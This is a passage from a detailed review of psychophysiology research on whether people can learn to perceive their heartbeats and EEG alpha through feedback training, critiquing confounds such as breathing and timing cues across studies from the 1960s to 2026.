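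This caused trouble in one of the earliest attempts at heart training. In 1960 Mandler and Kahn had one man say "fast" or "slow" whenever he felt his heart rate rising or falling, and told him when he was right. Kluvitse (1987) recounts the results in *Discrimination of Cardiac Activity*, a doctoral thesis on how to measure such abilities. The man performed at chance through 600 trials on the first day and reached 80 per cent on the second. On the third day the experimenters prompted him whenever his heart rate changed by two beats a minute, and he answered the last sixty prompts correctly. On the fourth day they stopped the feedback and he did worse. When they asked him how he had done it, he said he had been going by his breathing.

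The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so breathing is a good guide to small changes in heart rate. The man could already sense his breathing in the ordinary way, and he learned from the feedback how it related to his heart rate. An observer watching his chest could have learned the same rule.

Mandler and Kahn gave another subject similar information without telling him what it was about, asking him only to guess which of two lights would come on next. The right-hand light came on whenever his heart was speeding up, and the left-hand one whenever it was slowing down. After 4,675 trials he was still guessing at chance. Kluvitse was not surprised, since nothing in the instructions would have led the subject to connect the lights with his body. The result suggests that being given the correct answers is not enough, and that a trainee also needs some idea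 of what to pay attention to. Hefferline and Perera's subject needed no such idea, because he started out responding to a tone he could plainly hear.

Epstein and Stein (1974) asked people to press a button when their heart rate rose or fell. They also recorded the subjects' breathing and reported that nobody had manipulated it to get the answers. Before feedback, the subjects did no better than chance. They improved while the feedback was on and got worse when it stopped. Feedback may sharpen a sense of the heart that fades without it. Alternatively, the feedback itself may have given the subjects clues. For example, after a correct "rise", the rate is likely to fall soon. *Heart Rate as a Discriminative Stimulus* compares plain trial and error with a fading procedure like Hefferline and Perera's. Both methods made people more accurate at telling whether their heart rate was above or below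 its average.

### The Brener and Jones task

Jasper Brener, who supervised Kluvitse's thesis, wanted to know whether people could learn to detect single heartbeats. In 1974 he and Jones gave subjects trains of small vibrations to the wrist. On some trials, the R-wave, the tall spike in the electrocardiogram that marks the start of the heart's main contraction, triggered each vibration. On the others, a clock produced vibrations at the subject's average heart rate, regardless of when the heart beat. After each train, subjects said whether it had followed their heartbeats.

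Brener and Jones compared people who were told after each answer whether it was right with people who got no feedback. Subjects might have noticed that the clock was perfectly regular and the heart was not, so a third group got feedback while trying to tell the clock from a recording of heartbeats. If regularity was enough to tell the two apart, this group should have succeeded too.

Training continued until a subject got 80 per cent right over twenty consecutive trials. A person who guesses will get at least sixteen right in a given set of twenty only about six times in a thousand, but longer training gives more chances to reach that score by luck, so the comparison groups are important. Only the people who had feedback on their own hearts improved significantly between the tests before and after training, and they reached the 80 per cent mark in fewer trials than the other two groups, which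 stayed at chance.

Brener and Jones concluded that the trained group had learned to use internal events that accompany the heartbeat. Gannon (1977), in *The Role of Interoception in Learned Visceral Control*, showed how people could succeed at such a task without feeling their hearts. In her version, a line moved across a screen and ended at each heartbeat, and subjects had to say whether the line was following their heart live or replaying a recording of it. She listened over an intercom and watched an identical screen, and found that the subjects who learned the task were coughing, sighing, yawning or holding their breath, then checking whether the line responded.

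This could explain Brener and Jones's result. The group that judged recorded heartbeats could not have used the trick, because a recording does not change when the listener coughs. The group without feedback could have used it, but nobody told them when a method worked. Brener and Jones later accepted that subjects could solve the task through breathing or muscle tension, and argued that these were also internal events associated with the heart. A held breath is an internal event, but a person who notices how the wrist vibration changes when she holds her breath is observing an external signal. With her intercom and second screen, Gannon could have made the same judgement about that person.

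In 1976 Clemens and MacDonald replaced the clock with recorded heartbeats, so that both kinds of signal train were equally irregular, and scored subjects with a measure based on d′. Subjects could no longer tell the trains apart by their regularity, but they could still cough to change their heart rate and notice which train changed with it.

### Awareness theory

Brener's interest in detection came from a theory about control. Experimenters in the 1960s had shown that people could learn to change their heart rate using a display, but it was unclear why they couldn't do so already. Kleinman (1970), in *The development of voluntary cardiovascular control*, another thesis that Brener supervised, proposed that people lack voluntary control of the heart because the brain gets too little distinguishable information from it. Kleinman compared this to tabes dorsalis, a spinal cord disease that cuts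 off sensation from the muscles, so that patients can't stand upright unless they can see where their bodies are. On this view, a heart-rate display helps trainees control their hearts in the same way that sight helps these patients stand.

Brener went further, suggesting that the display could teach people to control a response without it. Kluvitse traces the idea to William James, who held that a voluntary act begins with an image of what the act is like. On this account, a trainee who watches her heart rate rise on the display learns which faint sensations go with the rise, which Brener called calibration. She stores the sensations as an image of the response and can later speed up her heart by trying to reproduce that image. Later writers called this account awareness theory or discrimination theory.

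If the theory is right, feedback training creates introspective access, or at least access to the body, and control depends on that access. Control and detection should then improve together, and both should become more specific to the trained response as training goes on, because the image becomes more exact.

Kleinman's first experiment supported the idea that learning to detect a response helps people control it. He trained people to detect their pulses and then asked them to raise and lower their heart rates, with and without a display. The trained group controlled their heart rates significantly better than the comparison subjects in both conditions. According to Kluvitse, subjects in the detection procedure that Kleinman and Brener used at the time first saw a light flash with each heartbeat and then had to press a button at each beat without the light. A press counted only if it came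 within 180 milliseconds of a beat, to exclude people who were just tapping at about the right speed.

Gannon criticised a similar experiment that Brener reported in 1974. The trained group heard a tone with each heartbeat, while the comparison group heard an irregular series of tones and had to reproduce it. The comparison group therefore never practised attending to their hearts, and they received less feedback about their heart rate before the test of heart-rate control. Either difference could explain why the trained group did better.

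In her own experiment, she gave several groups different kinds of information about their heartbeats. The group with beat-by-beat feedback estimated their heart rates best afterwards, although the groups had not been equal at the start. When she then asked everyone to change their heart rate, the groups did equally well. People raised it by about ten beats a minute and lowered it by about three and a half, which was typical, and she found no sign that the better detectors had better control. Ray (1974) had half his subjects watch a light that flashed with each of 200 heartbeats and try to connect it with sensations inside them, while the others relaxed. The training also made no significant difference to how well they controlled their heart rates, but it was brief and did not let people check whether they were detecting anything.

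In *The Acquisition of Autonomic Control Through Biofeedback*, Lacroix and Gowen (1981) trained 32 people over six sessions to raise and lower either their heart rate or the electrical conductance of their skin, which increases with sweating. On days 2, 5 and 9 they tested how well the trainees could detect changes in the response they were learning to control, and tried to work out what the trainees were basing their judgements on. They also recorded breathing and muscle activity to see whether control was becoming more specific to the heart or the skin.

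All three predictions they tested failed. People who were better at control were not better at detection, and neither skill became more specific with training. Participants learned to control their heart rates, Kluvitse notes, and raised them more successfully than they lowered them, but this was unrelated to how well they detected changes. If the 32 people were split evenly between the two responses, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant, so the experiment could have missed a weak connection between control and detection. The two predictions about specificity, which also failed, don't depend on comparing people in this way.

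### Why detection sometimes went with control

Several other studies did find that people who scored well on various tests of heartbeat detection tended to be better at raising their heart rate, but mostly not at lowering it. McFarland (1975), for example, had people press a button in time with their heartbeats. Their scores correlated at 0.50 with how much they could raise their heart rate, but not with how much they could lower it. Gannon pointed out that only 11 of McFarland's 21 subjects managed any increase and that the average increase was 1.2 beats a minute, far below the usual figure. Awareness theory doesn't explain why sensing the heart should help only with speeding it up.

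Breathing offers a likely explanation. In 1981 Ross and Brener trained twenty people on both the Brener and Jones task and a newer one that people could not solve by using their breathing. Those who began with the Brener and Jones task later changed their heart rates more than those who began with the newer one. People who used "active" methods, such as using their breathing, tended to do better on the Brener and Jones task and were also better at raising their heart rates on request. A year earlier, Carroll and Whellock had asked people to breathe hard, lightly or normally before adjusting a flashing light to match their heart rate. Those who had used their breathing as a guide produced larger increases when they later tried to speed up their hearts.

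A person who finds out that heavy breathing speeds up her heart can use this to pass both a test of detection and a test of control. The two scores will then correlate even if she feels nothing in her chest. Changes in breathing don't fully explain control, though. In 1967 Brener and Hothersall successfully trained people to raise and lower their heart rates while breathing in time with a pacing signal.

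Lacroix (1981), in a companion article, reviewed the biofeedback studies, found little convincing evidence for Brener's account, and proposed a two-process theory instead. He argued that a trainee usually already knows actions that affect the heart, such as tensing muscles or imagining something exciting, and uses the feedback to learn which of them works. Only if she has no effective action, or can't access one, does she search for sensations that correlate with the display, as Brener described. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans describe how the two processes might alternate. After finding a sensation that correlates with the signal, the learner guesses which part of the body it comes from, then returns to choosing actions that might affect that part.

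On this theory, feedback training has much less to do with introspection. A trainee who discovers that picturing a race speeds up her heart has learned a fact about cause and effect, but she has no more access to her heart than before. Someone who read about the trick could use it just as well. The people in the alpha experiments who stopped trying to see in a dim room had probably made a similar discovery.

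Lacroix's account suggests that trainees should be able to say what they did, since they chose it. Early studies of trainees' reports had led many psychologists to believe that people can learn to control a bodily response without being aware of it. In the stricter test reported in *Awareness of the Response After Feedback Training for Changes in Heart Rate*, experimenters trained people without telling them which response they were controlling, then asked them to write down what they had done. Independent judges, who knew what kinds of activity affect the heart and the skin, tried to identify each person's response from these accounts. *Relation of Learned Heart Rate Control to Self-Report in Different Task Environments* notes that newer evidence from this period had called the older view into question. But a report such as "I tensed my legs and breathed faster" could lead judges to the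 right answer without showing that the trainee felt her heart respond, because it shows only that she was aware of her actions.

### Judging whether a flash is in time with the heart

Whitehead and colleagues (1977) designed the task that Ross and Brener used alongside the older one. Each flash of light follows the subject's own heartbeat, coming 128 milliseconds after the R-wave on half the trials and 384 milliseconds after it on the other half. The subject says whether the flashes are immediate or delayed. Holding one's breath slows the flashes equally in both kinds of trial, so it doesn't help the subject tell them apart. Whitehead and colleagues chose the short delay so that the flashes would seem to coincide with the felt beat, based on estimates of when the pressure from the contraction would reach sensors in and near the heart.

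To succeed, a person has to see the flash, feel the beat and judge whether they happen together. The strength of combining an internal signal with an external one is that someone who knows her approximate heart rate but feels nothing can't solve the task, though she can do well on tasks that ask her to count or tap out her heartbeats. But the combination also makes the task demanding, and some critics have objected that it does not direct attention solely inward. Rominger, Graßmann and colleagues (2021), in *Does contingent biofeedback improve cardiac interoception?*, reply that bringing the two kinds of signal together is itself part of interoception.

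Most of Whitehead's subjects were poor at detecting their heartbeats. Each did 200 trials, and Brener and Ring (2016), in *Towards a psychophysics of interoceptive processes*, give their median d′ as 0.33, or about 57 per cent correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. Only about one in four reached 0.75, the score Whitehead's team required to count someone as a heartbeat detector, which corresponds to about 65 per cent. Whitehead paid his subjects for correct answers only after the whole experiment was over, and Kluvitse thought that they might have done better if they had learned the result of each trial immediately. Contrary to awareness theory, the team also found that people's scores were unrelated to how well they could control their heart rates.

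The low scores might show that few people can feel their hearts at rest, or they might come from the choice of delays. Kluvitse first found that people could judge the timing of two external signals very accurately. She then let people choose, from a range of delays, the one at which a tone seemed simultaneous with their heartbeat, and they reliably chose delays of about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The midpoint between Whitehead's two delays is 256 milliseconds. Someone who felt each beat exactly then would find the early flash 128 milliseconds too soon and the late flash 128 milliseconds too late, so she would have no good reason to call either one "immediate", however accurately she sensed her heartbeat.

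Later experiments support this explanation. Okifuji and colleagues found that people did better with delays of 250 and 550 milliseconds than with 100 and 400, even though the delays in each pair were 300 milliseconds apart. Stormer and colleagues set the delays at a quarter and three-quarters of the time between a person's beats, and their subjects' d′ was 1.14, compared with 0.61 on Whitehead's version. Katkin and colleagues made the late flashes easier to recognise by letting the delay grow with each beat, but Brener and Ring point out that this also spaced the flashes more widely, so a subject could answer from the rhythm of the lights without feeling any heartbeats.

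This matters for training because feedback could raise a person's score on Whitehead's task in two ways. It might make her better at feeling her heartbeat, or she might learn from it that the experimenter calls flashes that seem slightly early "immediate" and flashes that seem slightly late "delayed". In the second case, she could already feel her heartbeat and has only learned how to label the trials, much as Kamiya's subjects may have learned to answer "B" when they were picturing something. She would be using her sense of her heart in both cases, but feedback would have improved that sense only in the first.

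### Whether the skill carries over

If training gives someone better access to her heartbeat, the improvement should show on any fair test of it. Researchers in the early 1980s found little sign that the tests measured one ability. Jones, O'Leary and Pipkin (1984) gave 24 untrained people fifty trials each on the Whitehead task and on the Brener and Jones task, and counted 64 per cent correct as better than chance. Eight people passed only the Whitehead task, four passed only the Brener and Jones task, and one passed both. Guessing would have produced only one or two passes in the 48 attempts, so some of these people were detecting something. But scores on the two tasks were essentially uncorrelated (−0.11). Ross and Brener found no relationship either, even after training people to a high level on both.

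Training transferred better between tasks that people could solve with the same method. Grigg and Ashton (1982) trained people to say in which of two four-second periods their heart had beaten faster, and the skill carried over to the Brener and Jones task. People can solve both tasks by breathing. Kluvitse concluded that cardiac perception might have several parts, and that no single task could represent them all. Alternatively, people may have been learning different sets of cues, only some of which came from the heart.

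Untrained people were also inconsistent from day to day. Clemens (1979) tested subjects on five consecutive days and gave them feedback only on the third. He described their scores before the feedback as "distressingly unreliable". Afterward, with no further feedback, their scores became more consistent, especially among those who had learned the task. This is some evidence that even a short period of feedback has a lasting effect. It is unclear what changed, because people become more consistent when they settle on one method, whether they feel for their heartbeat or hold their breath.

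*The Effects of a 3-Week Heartbeat Perception Training on Interoceptive Abilities* (2022) describes a 1990 study in which Schandry and Weitkunat had people press a button after every heartbeat they felt, over several blocks of training, and played a tone when they were correct. One group heard the tone at the same volume throughout, while for the other it faded, as it had for Hefferline and Perera's subjects. Both groups became more accurate on a task they had not trained on, the Whitehead task, which requires a different judgement and no button presses in time with the heart.

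This is better evidence than a gain on the training task itself, because learning to press at one's average heart rate, or in time with a tone, doesn't help a person judge whether a flash comes early or late. The brain's electrical response to the heartbeat also differed before and after training, most clearly between 250 and 400 milliseconds after the R-wave, soon after people seem to feel the beat. But both groups had trained, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training from the effect of repeating the test. People who spend a session attending to their chests may also have a larger brain response because they are paying more attention.

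The difference between the groups is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn to rely on their own sensations as the external signal disappears. If they did, fading the tone should have helped, since it leaves trainees with only their heartbeats to go by, but the group whose tone stayed loud did better afterwards. The constant tone may have given them longer to learn what their heartbeat felt like, or it may have taught them when to expect it, which could help them judge the flashes. Rominger and colleagues used a related form of training in a larger trial with an untrained comparison group and found no such carry-over to the discrimination task.

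## Repeating the alpha experiment with the confounds removed, 2002 to 2026

For almost two decades after the Japanese experiment of 1984, very few researchers tested whether people can detect their own brain activity. Most researchers who used feedback trained people to control that activity instead. A study of this kind of control then reopened the question of whether people can detect it.

### Estimating a shift one has just made

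Kotchoubey, Kübler and colleagues (2002), in *Can Humans Perceive Their Brain States?*, started from the fact that brain tissue has no receptors for its own activity, so people can't sense that activity as they sense pressure on the skin. But people can learn to control their brain activity, which suggested that they might learn to perceive it too.

The patients were learning to control slow cortical potentials, gradual shifts in the brain's voltage that can last several seconds. In separate "probe" sessions, each patient estimated how good a shift he had just produced. The estimates came closer to the recorded amplitudes as training continued, and the ability to judge the potentials was associated with the ability to control them. Neither changes in muscle tension nor general alertness explained the result.

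But the patients could also have judged their results from their own effort. A patient whose mind wandered halfway through a trial could guess that the shift had come out badly, and he could have done this before any training. His estimates could even improve without any change in what he perceived. As he gained control, a good effort would produce a good shift more reliably, so he could predict the recording better from how hard he had concentrated. Kotchoubey and colleagues concluded that people can learn to perceive the neural activity of their brains, but they also discussed other interpretations.

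Separating perception from effort requires trials in which the trainee isn't trying to change anything. Kamiya's bell procedure provided these, at least in principle.

### A computer in place of the experimenter

Frederick returned to that procedure in 2012, with a computer doing what Kamiya's experimenter had done by eye. He first recorded 150 seconds of each participant's brain activity as a baseline for judging whether that person's alpha was strong or weak. During the task, the software sounded a prompt when alpha fell below the 30th percentile of the baseline (weaker than in 70 per cent of the recording) or rose above the 70th. The participant pressed a key for "high" or "low" and learned at once whether the answer was right.

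The software also kept updating the baseline. In the automated experiment by Orne's group, alpha had risen from day to day until the equipment could hardly detect any gaps. With a moving baseline, "high" always means high compared with the person's own recent recording, so the software can keep detecting both states.

Frederick tested 106 people and reported that 75 per cent achieved significant discrimination within nine sessions, with scores rising as they practised. *Interactions Between Discrimination and Control of EEG Alpha*, a 2015 paper from his laboratory, gives the result at a stricter threshold. By the seventh session, 56 per cent had at least one session with a score that guessing would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Guessing alone would get about 7 per cent of people that far. Some people passed on only part of a session, which gives a guesser more chances, but 56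 per cent is still far above the rate expected by chance.

These percentages probably don't describe all 106 people. His laboratory's later papers treat 40 of them, or 38 per cent, as successful. The figures are consistent if many people stopped coming before their ninth session and the 75 per cent describes only those who continued.

The size of the scores is more informative than the number of passes. The successful participants averaged 69.2 per cent in the sessions, or parts of sessions, in which they passed and 50.1 per cent in the others, or roughly 55 per cent overall across some 18,800 trials. If 106 people had each guessed on about 500 trials, the best 40 would have averaged only about 52 per cent. So some of Frederick's participants were probably detecting something, but most did so weakly and inconsistently. Frederick's best 40 were still below 52 per cent in their third session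 and just under 57 per cent in their tenth, whereas Kamiya had reported near-perfect scores within 500 trials.

People did better when alpha was extreme, below the 10th or above the 90th percentile, than when it was near the 30th or 70th. They also did better when the software averaged alpha over two or four seconds instead of one, when it used a band 5 Hz wide around the person's own peak frequency, and when it measured alpha's absolute strength. Frederick took these results as a sign that detecting alpha works like a sense, since people can tell a bright light from a dim one more easily than they can tell apart two lights of medium brightness. He later compared it with the flashes people see when they press on a closed eyelid, where more pressure gives more light even though they don't perceive the pressure as such.

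The pattern doesn't require a new sense, though. If strong alpha goes with an unoccupied mind, very strong alpha should go with a very unoccupied one, which anybody would find easier to recognise. Extreme states are also rarer, so the software takes longer to find them, and a long wait can be a clue.

Frederick's participants also had an advantage over Kamiya's, because written instructions told them that high alpha usually means a relaxed, alert state and might come from emptying the mind, while low alpha goes with imagining, planning or inner speech. The instructions presented this as a rough guide and encouraged people to go by their own experience. But a participant could still notice in the ordinary way that she was thinking about lunch, apply the guide and answer "low". If the guide was even roughly right for her, she would score above chance without learning anything new about herself.

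### Whether one skill helps the other

Awareness theory predicts that training in detection should improve control. Frederick's laboratory tested this three times.

The 2015 paper describes a pilot study in which six people had seven sessions of control training, each followed by detection training. Four of them passed the detection test in at least one session, always on days when their control was also among their best. But the correlation between raw control and detection scores was only 0.34, which was not significant for so few people. It became significant when the researchers sorted sessions into good and bad, though they acknowledged that this could look like choosing the method to suit the result. Both skills also improved over the sessions, so practice alone might have made them rise together.

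In 2016 Frederick and colleagues gave one group seven sessions of control training and then three of detection training. A second group did seven sessions of detection and then three of control. A third group split every session between the two and did no better at either skill than the other groups. Only control training carried over to the other skill. People who had learned control then averaged 81 per cent correct on detection, while the group that started with detection did not average more than 55 per cent in any of its seven sessions.

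Frederick and colleagues pointed out that people who have barely learned to detect alpha have little to transfer, so the experiment was a weak test of whether detection helps control. But a trainee could reach the score of 81 per cent without perceiving alpha. In this kind of task, the software chooses in advance whether the next trial will be high or low and then waits for that state to occur. The instructions for the 2015 study advised people to try changing their mental state if they had waited a long time for a prompt. Suppose a trainee has learned that emptying her mind raises her alpha and picturing a scene lowers it. She empties her mind for half a minute and hears no prompt, so she switches to picturing a scene, hears the prompt and answers "low". She is right because she knows what she has just done. Black, Cott and Pavloski in 1977, and Lacroix in 1981, argued that people who detected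 alpha successfully were probably only reporting this kind of effort. That would explain why control helps detection much more than detection helps control.

In 2019 Frederick and colleagues tested this argument. The computer announced "high trial" or "low trial", and participants pressed a button when they believed they had reached that state. After each correct press, the required state switched. For the last 13 participants, the researchers also recorded the share of time that alpha was on the correct side of the middle of its recent range, which is the score a participant would get by manipulating alpha without being able to detect it.

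They added this measure after people scored significantly below 50 per cent, the assumed chance level, in 22 of 74 sessions. One person scored 31, 18 and 35 per cent in his three sessions. The task itself produced these low scores. A correct "high" press happens when alpha is high, and the next trial then requires low alpha, which took about three and a half seconds on average to arrive. Trials therefore tended to begin in the wrong state, and the true chance level was about 44 per cent. Of the 31 sessions with the new measure, 19 were significantly above their own chance level and only one was below. By the third session, the average score was 56.4 per cent.

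Participants probably did notice something that they used to decide when to press. They could also have beaten the 44 per cent by waiting a few seconds after each switch, which would have given their alpha time to recover, but this explanation is unlikely. It predicts that slower presses would be more accurate, and Frederick and colleagues found no relation between waiting time and accuracy in the successful sessions. Participants may have sensed that they had managed to stop picturing things, which would be knowledge of the mental act itself as well as of the effort to perform it.

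The mistakes don't quite fit the comparison with a sense. Correct "low" presses came more often in the lowest tenth of the alpha range than just below the middle, as expected if people responded to alpha's strength. But when people wrongly pressed "low", their alpha was as likely to be extremely high as slightly high. Someone who can tell warm water from cool should rarely mistake boiling water for cool. Frederick and colleagues called the finding mysterious and suggested that people might search for a match to a remembered pattern. Some of the large errors might also come from people pressing too early, while their alpha was still in the previous state.

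The experiment gave little support to the idea that detection training improves control. People who alternated between the two tasks were better at control than people who practised only control, but only in the second half of the first session. The difference came mostly from the control-only group, whose gap between raised and lowered alpha fell from 11 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In the group with detection training, the gap rose from about 7 to 11 per cent. The detection task may simply have relieved the boredom of practising control.

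### Clues that need no access

In *Conditional Discrimination of EEG Alpha*, Kuroda and Kawanabe (2026) count only one successful replication of Kamiya's result, with accuracy slightly above chance. They say participants might have got the answer from how long they waited for the prompt, unequal numbers of high and low trials, or slow drift in alpha.

If there are more trials of one state than the other, a trainee can raise her score by favouring the more common answer. Alpha also changes gradually, so when trials follow one another quickly, the state that feedback has just revealed is likely to be the state on the next trial too. Suppose that the state repeats on 70 per cent of trials, and that a trainee feels nothing at all but always answers with the state she was told for the previous trial. She will be right on 70 trials in 100, a score that someone guessing at random would match or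 beat in only about one run of 100 trials in 25,000.

Scoring her answers with signal detection theory wouldn't reveal that she is repeating the last correct answer. If the two states are equally common, her d′ is 1.05, the same as for an unbiased trainee who gets 70 per cent right by sensing her alpha. The formula corrects for a preference for one answer but not for this habit. Switching off the feedback would reveal it, because she would no longer know which answer to repeat.

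Waiting time is a subtler clue, which Orne and Wilson had warned about in 1978. If the software usually finds low states sooner than high ones, a trainee who answers "low" after short waits and "high" after long ones will beat chance. Drift also makes the wait a clue, even when the software picks high and low trials at random. After a high trial, alpha may still be above the threshold, so the prompt for another high trial comes almost at once, whereas the software must wait for alpha to fall before prompting a low trial. A short wait therefore suggests that the answer is the same as last time, and a long one that it has changed.

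One person in an earlier study from Frederick's laboratory had reached a significant score this way, by repeating the previous answer on trials that came within eight seconds. In the 2015 paper, Frederick, Dunn and Collura measured how much this clue could help. In the pilot sessions that people had not passed, the state repeated 54.3 per cent of the time when the prompt came after the minimum wait of 8.1 seconds, but only 26.6 per cent of the time after waits of more than 45 seconds. Very long waits were rare, so a trainee who used this information perfectly would have scored only 53.8 per cent overall, and about 53 per cent in the 2012 data. Copying the last answer on every trial would not have helped in either study, because the software's random choices made the state repeat slightly less than half the time.

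On average, people made little use of the timing clue, which accounted for less than one point of the average score of 69.2 per cent in the successful 2012 sessions. But six of the 36 people had suspiciously large gains from it, and two of those six would not have passed without it. One of the two scored 73.5 per cent, about 11 points of which could have come from repeating the last answer after short waits. A man who scored 94.1 per cent still had a highly significant score after the researchers subtracted everything the timing could explain.

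In the five successful sessions of the pilot, the clue was much stronger. The state repeated on 83.6 per cent of the trials with the shortest wait, and someone who used the timing perfectly could have scored 63.6 per cent. Frederick and colleagues suggested that the trainees had learned to hold their alpha steady between prompts. But the stronger clue may instead result from how the researchers chose these sessions. They picked them for their high scores, and sessions in which the timing gave away more answers would be more likely to produce high scores. The trainees were right on 82.7 per cent of trials that repeated the previous state and on only 52.8 per cent of those that didn't, so they clearly tended to repeat their previous answer. The researchers pointed out that this might be honest, since someone who feels no different from a moment ago has good reason to give the same answer again.

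### The moving bar

Frederick's laboratory planned to balance the repeats at each length of wait. Kuroda and Kawanabe instead changed what participants had to judge, in an experiment published in September 2026. Participants watched a bar that moved up and down as their alpha changed. The bar moved in the same direction as alpha on some trials and in the opposite direction on others, and participants had to say which kind of trial it was.

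This removes all three clues. Every trial lasts equally long, so participants can't use the waiting time as a clue. The experimenters decide which way the bar moves, so they can present the two kinds of trial equally often. Slow drift in alpha doesn't help participants either, because the right answer doesn't depend on alpha's level.

Of the five participants whose data Kuroda and Kawanabe could evaluate, three succeeded. If each person's test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, three or more successes out of five would happen by luck only about once in 900 experiments. The result therefore supports the claim that some people can do the task, but it gives very little information about how many can, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. It also matters how many participants had no usable data, and whether the researchers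 set the grounds for excluding them before seeing the scores. Kuroda and Kawanabe conclude that alpha discrimination appears to be replicable, partly because their 60 per cent success rate is similar to the original study's. But Kamiya's 1962 abstract described six people who learned and didn't give the number who had tried, so the original rate is hard to determine.

Kamiya's subjects had to name the state they were in, whereas here a person has to compare something she feels with something she sees, much as in Whitehead's task of judging whether flashes are in time with the heart. This has the advantage that knowing how alpha usually behaves doesn't give her the answer. It also requires less in one way, since she only needs to notice that something in her is changing along with the bar or against it. She might do that without being able to say whether her alpha is high or low at a given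 moment. Someone who can name the state but is slow to notice it changing might fail, though.

The bar could also help people who cannot sense their alpha. Gannon's subjects coughed or held their breath to find out whether a line was following their hearts. Similarly, a trainee who knows that picturing a beach lowers her alpha could picture one and watch the bar. If the bar falls, it is following her alpha, and if it rises, it is moving the opposite way. She would need some control over her alpha, but no ability to detect it. Her score would depend on the bar and the rule that picturing a beach lowers her alpha, so anyone who knew when she was picturing it could do as well.

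Trainees might also be getting the answer from the bar alone. Alpha often comes in bursts out of a quieter background, so a bar that follows it would tend to jump upward briefly, and a reversed bar would tend to drop briefly. A trainee with feedback on her answers could learn to tell these apart without consulting her own state. Brener and Jones worried about a similar problem, so they tested whether people could tell a recorded heartbeat from a clock. Researchers could run an equivalent test here by showing the bar to people whose brains are not controlling it and checking whether they can sort the trials. Kuroda and Kawanabe have made their EEG recordings available for non-commercial research, and the bar's path could be reconstructed from them.

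### Alpha that rises without training

The evidence for claims about control is weaker. Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, randomly assigned 60 young adults to real or sham feedback. Everyone watched a grey circle for 24 one-minute trials and tried to find thoughts that would make it larger. For half of them, the circle's size depended on their own alpha, and for the other half it depended on recordings of other people's alpha. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Maaz and colleagues also included 32 people from their own earlier experiment, who had only watched a similar circle.

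Alpha rose over the trials in all three groups, with no sign that it rose faster in any of them. How often the circle changed size, from once to ten times a second, made no difference either. Alpha went on rising in eight more trials with a circle that stayed the same size. This continued rise also appeared in people who had received false information and in people who had never tried to change anything, so it was not good evidence of learned control, though a rise without the display normally would be. Theta, a slower rhythm, and the sensorimotor rhythm, a slightly faster one, rose too, so the cause was probably something more general than alpha training, such as people settling into a repetitive task.

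Maaz and colleagues describe the evidence against a benefit from real feedback as extreme. At the electrode that controlled the circle, they found the data more than 100 times as likely if real feedback made no difference to the rise in alpha as if it did. This ratio, a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible beforehand. They allowed for effects about fifty times the size of the rise they observed, which counts heavily against any small effect. Their estimates are less conclusive, because alpha rose by about 0.02 standard deviations per trial and the difference in the rise between real and sham feedback could plausibly have been as large as 0.017 in one direction or 0.014 in the other. The study shows that alpha rises without real feedback, but it can't exclude a modest extra benefit within a single session.

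Other experiments suggest that feedback sometimes helps. In *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect for Participants*, Biswas and Ray (2019) gave each of 24 people a mix of real and replayed feedback while their eyes were closed. Training didn't significantly raise alpha over the session. But 11 people had more alpha with real feedback than with replays, or six after a correction for the number of people tested. The benefit appeared mainly in people whose alpha otherwise faded during a trial. In a study by Soriano and colleagues that combined feedback with meditation instructions, people produced more alpha while training to raise it than while training to lower it, but their alpha at rest showed no lasting change afterwards. Paskewitz and Orne pointed out in the 1970s that such a gap may come mostly from people suppressing alpha when asked to lower it.

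The findings of Maaz and colleagues weaken claims that people can detect their alpha less than claims that feedback taught them to raise it. The evidence for learning to raise alpha is the rise itself, so a group that shows the same rise without feedback removes most of that evidence. Claims about detection rely on people's answers matching the state of their alpha trial by trial, and a steady rise over an hour doesn't tell anyone whether alpha is high or low at a given prompt. The rise could distort the scores if the thresholds were fixed, by making high trials more common and low ones slower to arrive, as happened to Orne's group. A baseline that moves with the person's alpha removes most of that distortion, and the bar task doesn't depend on the level of alpha.

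Frederick's measure of control also avoids part of the problem. In the 2015 and 2019 studies, his laboratory scored control as the difference between runs in which people tried to raise alpha and runs in which they tried to lower it. The raising runs came first in the 2015 study, so a steady spontaneous rise in alpha would have made control look worse.

The 2016 finding that control training improves detection is more open to doubt, because none of the three groups received sham control training. Perhaps anyone would get better at the detection task after seven sessions of sitting quietly with their eyes closed, trying to influence a signal. The 1984 Japanese experiment is some evidence against this, since its yoked group spent just as long trying to raise alpha and became no more accurate, but that group had only three five-minute sessions.

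## Control of brain patterns without awareness, 2011 to 2020

Alpha is a coarse signal, a single number for the strength of a rhythm across a large part of the head, and trainees can often say roughly what they did to change it. From 2011, researchers at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, trained people to control a much finer signal, the pattern of activity within particular brain regions, and told them almost nothing about it. The trainees learned to produce the pattern, and afterwards their vision, confidence or fear had changed as the researchers had planned. When the researchers asked what the training had been about, the trainees' answers were no better than guesses. If these results hold up, feedback can teach people to control a brain state without giving them introspective access to it.

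### From a brain scan to a green disc

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, used a method they call decoded neurofeedback to test whether the adult visual cortex can still change. They asked whether people get better at recognising stripes at a certain tilt by repeatedly producing the brain activity that goes with seeing them, without seeing any stripes.

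The researchers first identified the target pattern in each of ten people. Each person looked at striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees, seeing each tilt 80 times, while an fMRI scanner recorded activity in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, some of which respond slightly more to one tilt than to another. A pattern-recognition program, the decoder, selected about 239 useful voxels per person and gave each one a weight for each tilt.

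To classify a new scan, the decoder multiplies the activity of each voxel by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one score s for each tilt. It then turns the scores into likelihoods. If the target is 70 degrees, its likelihood is

L = e^s(70) / (e^s(10) + e^s(70) + e^s(130))

When the three scores are equal, L is one third, the chance level. If the target's score is one point above the other two, L is about 0.58.

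For the training, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the three tilts, without saying which one or that the training involved tilts. No stripes appeared on the screen. They told participants to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make a green disc, which appeared six seconds later, as large as possible. The size of the disc showed L for the target tilt, and a larger average disc earned a larger bonus. Four people trained for five days and six for ten days, with up to 180 attempts a day.

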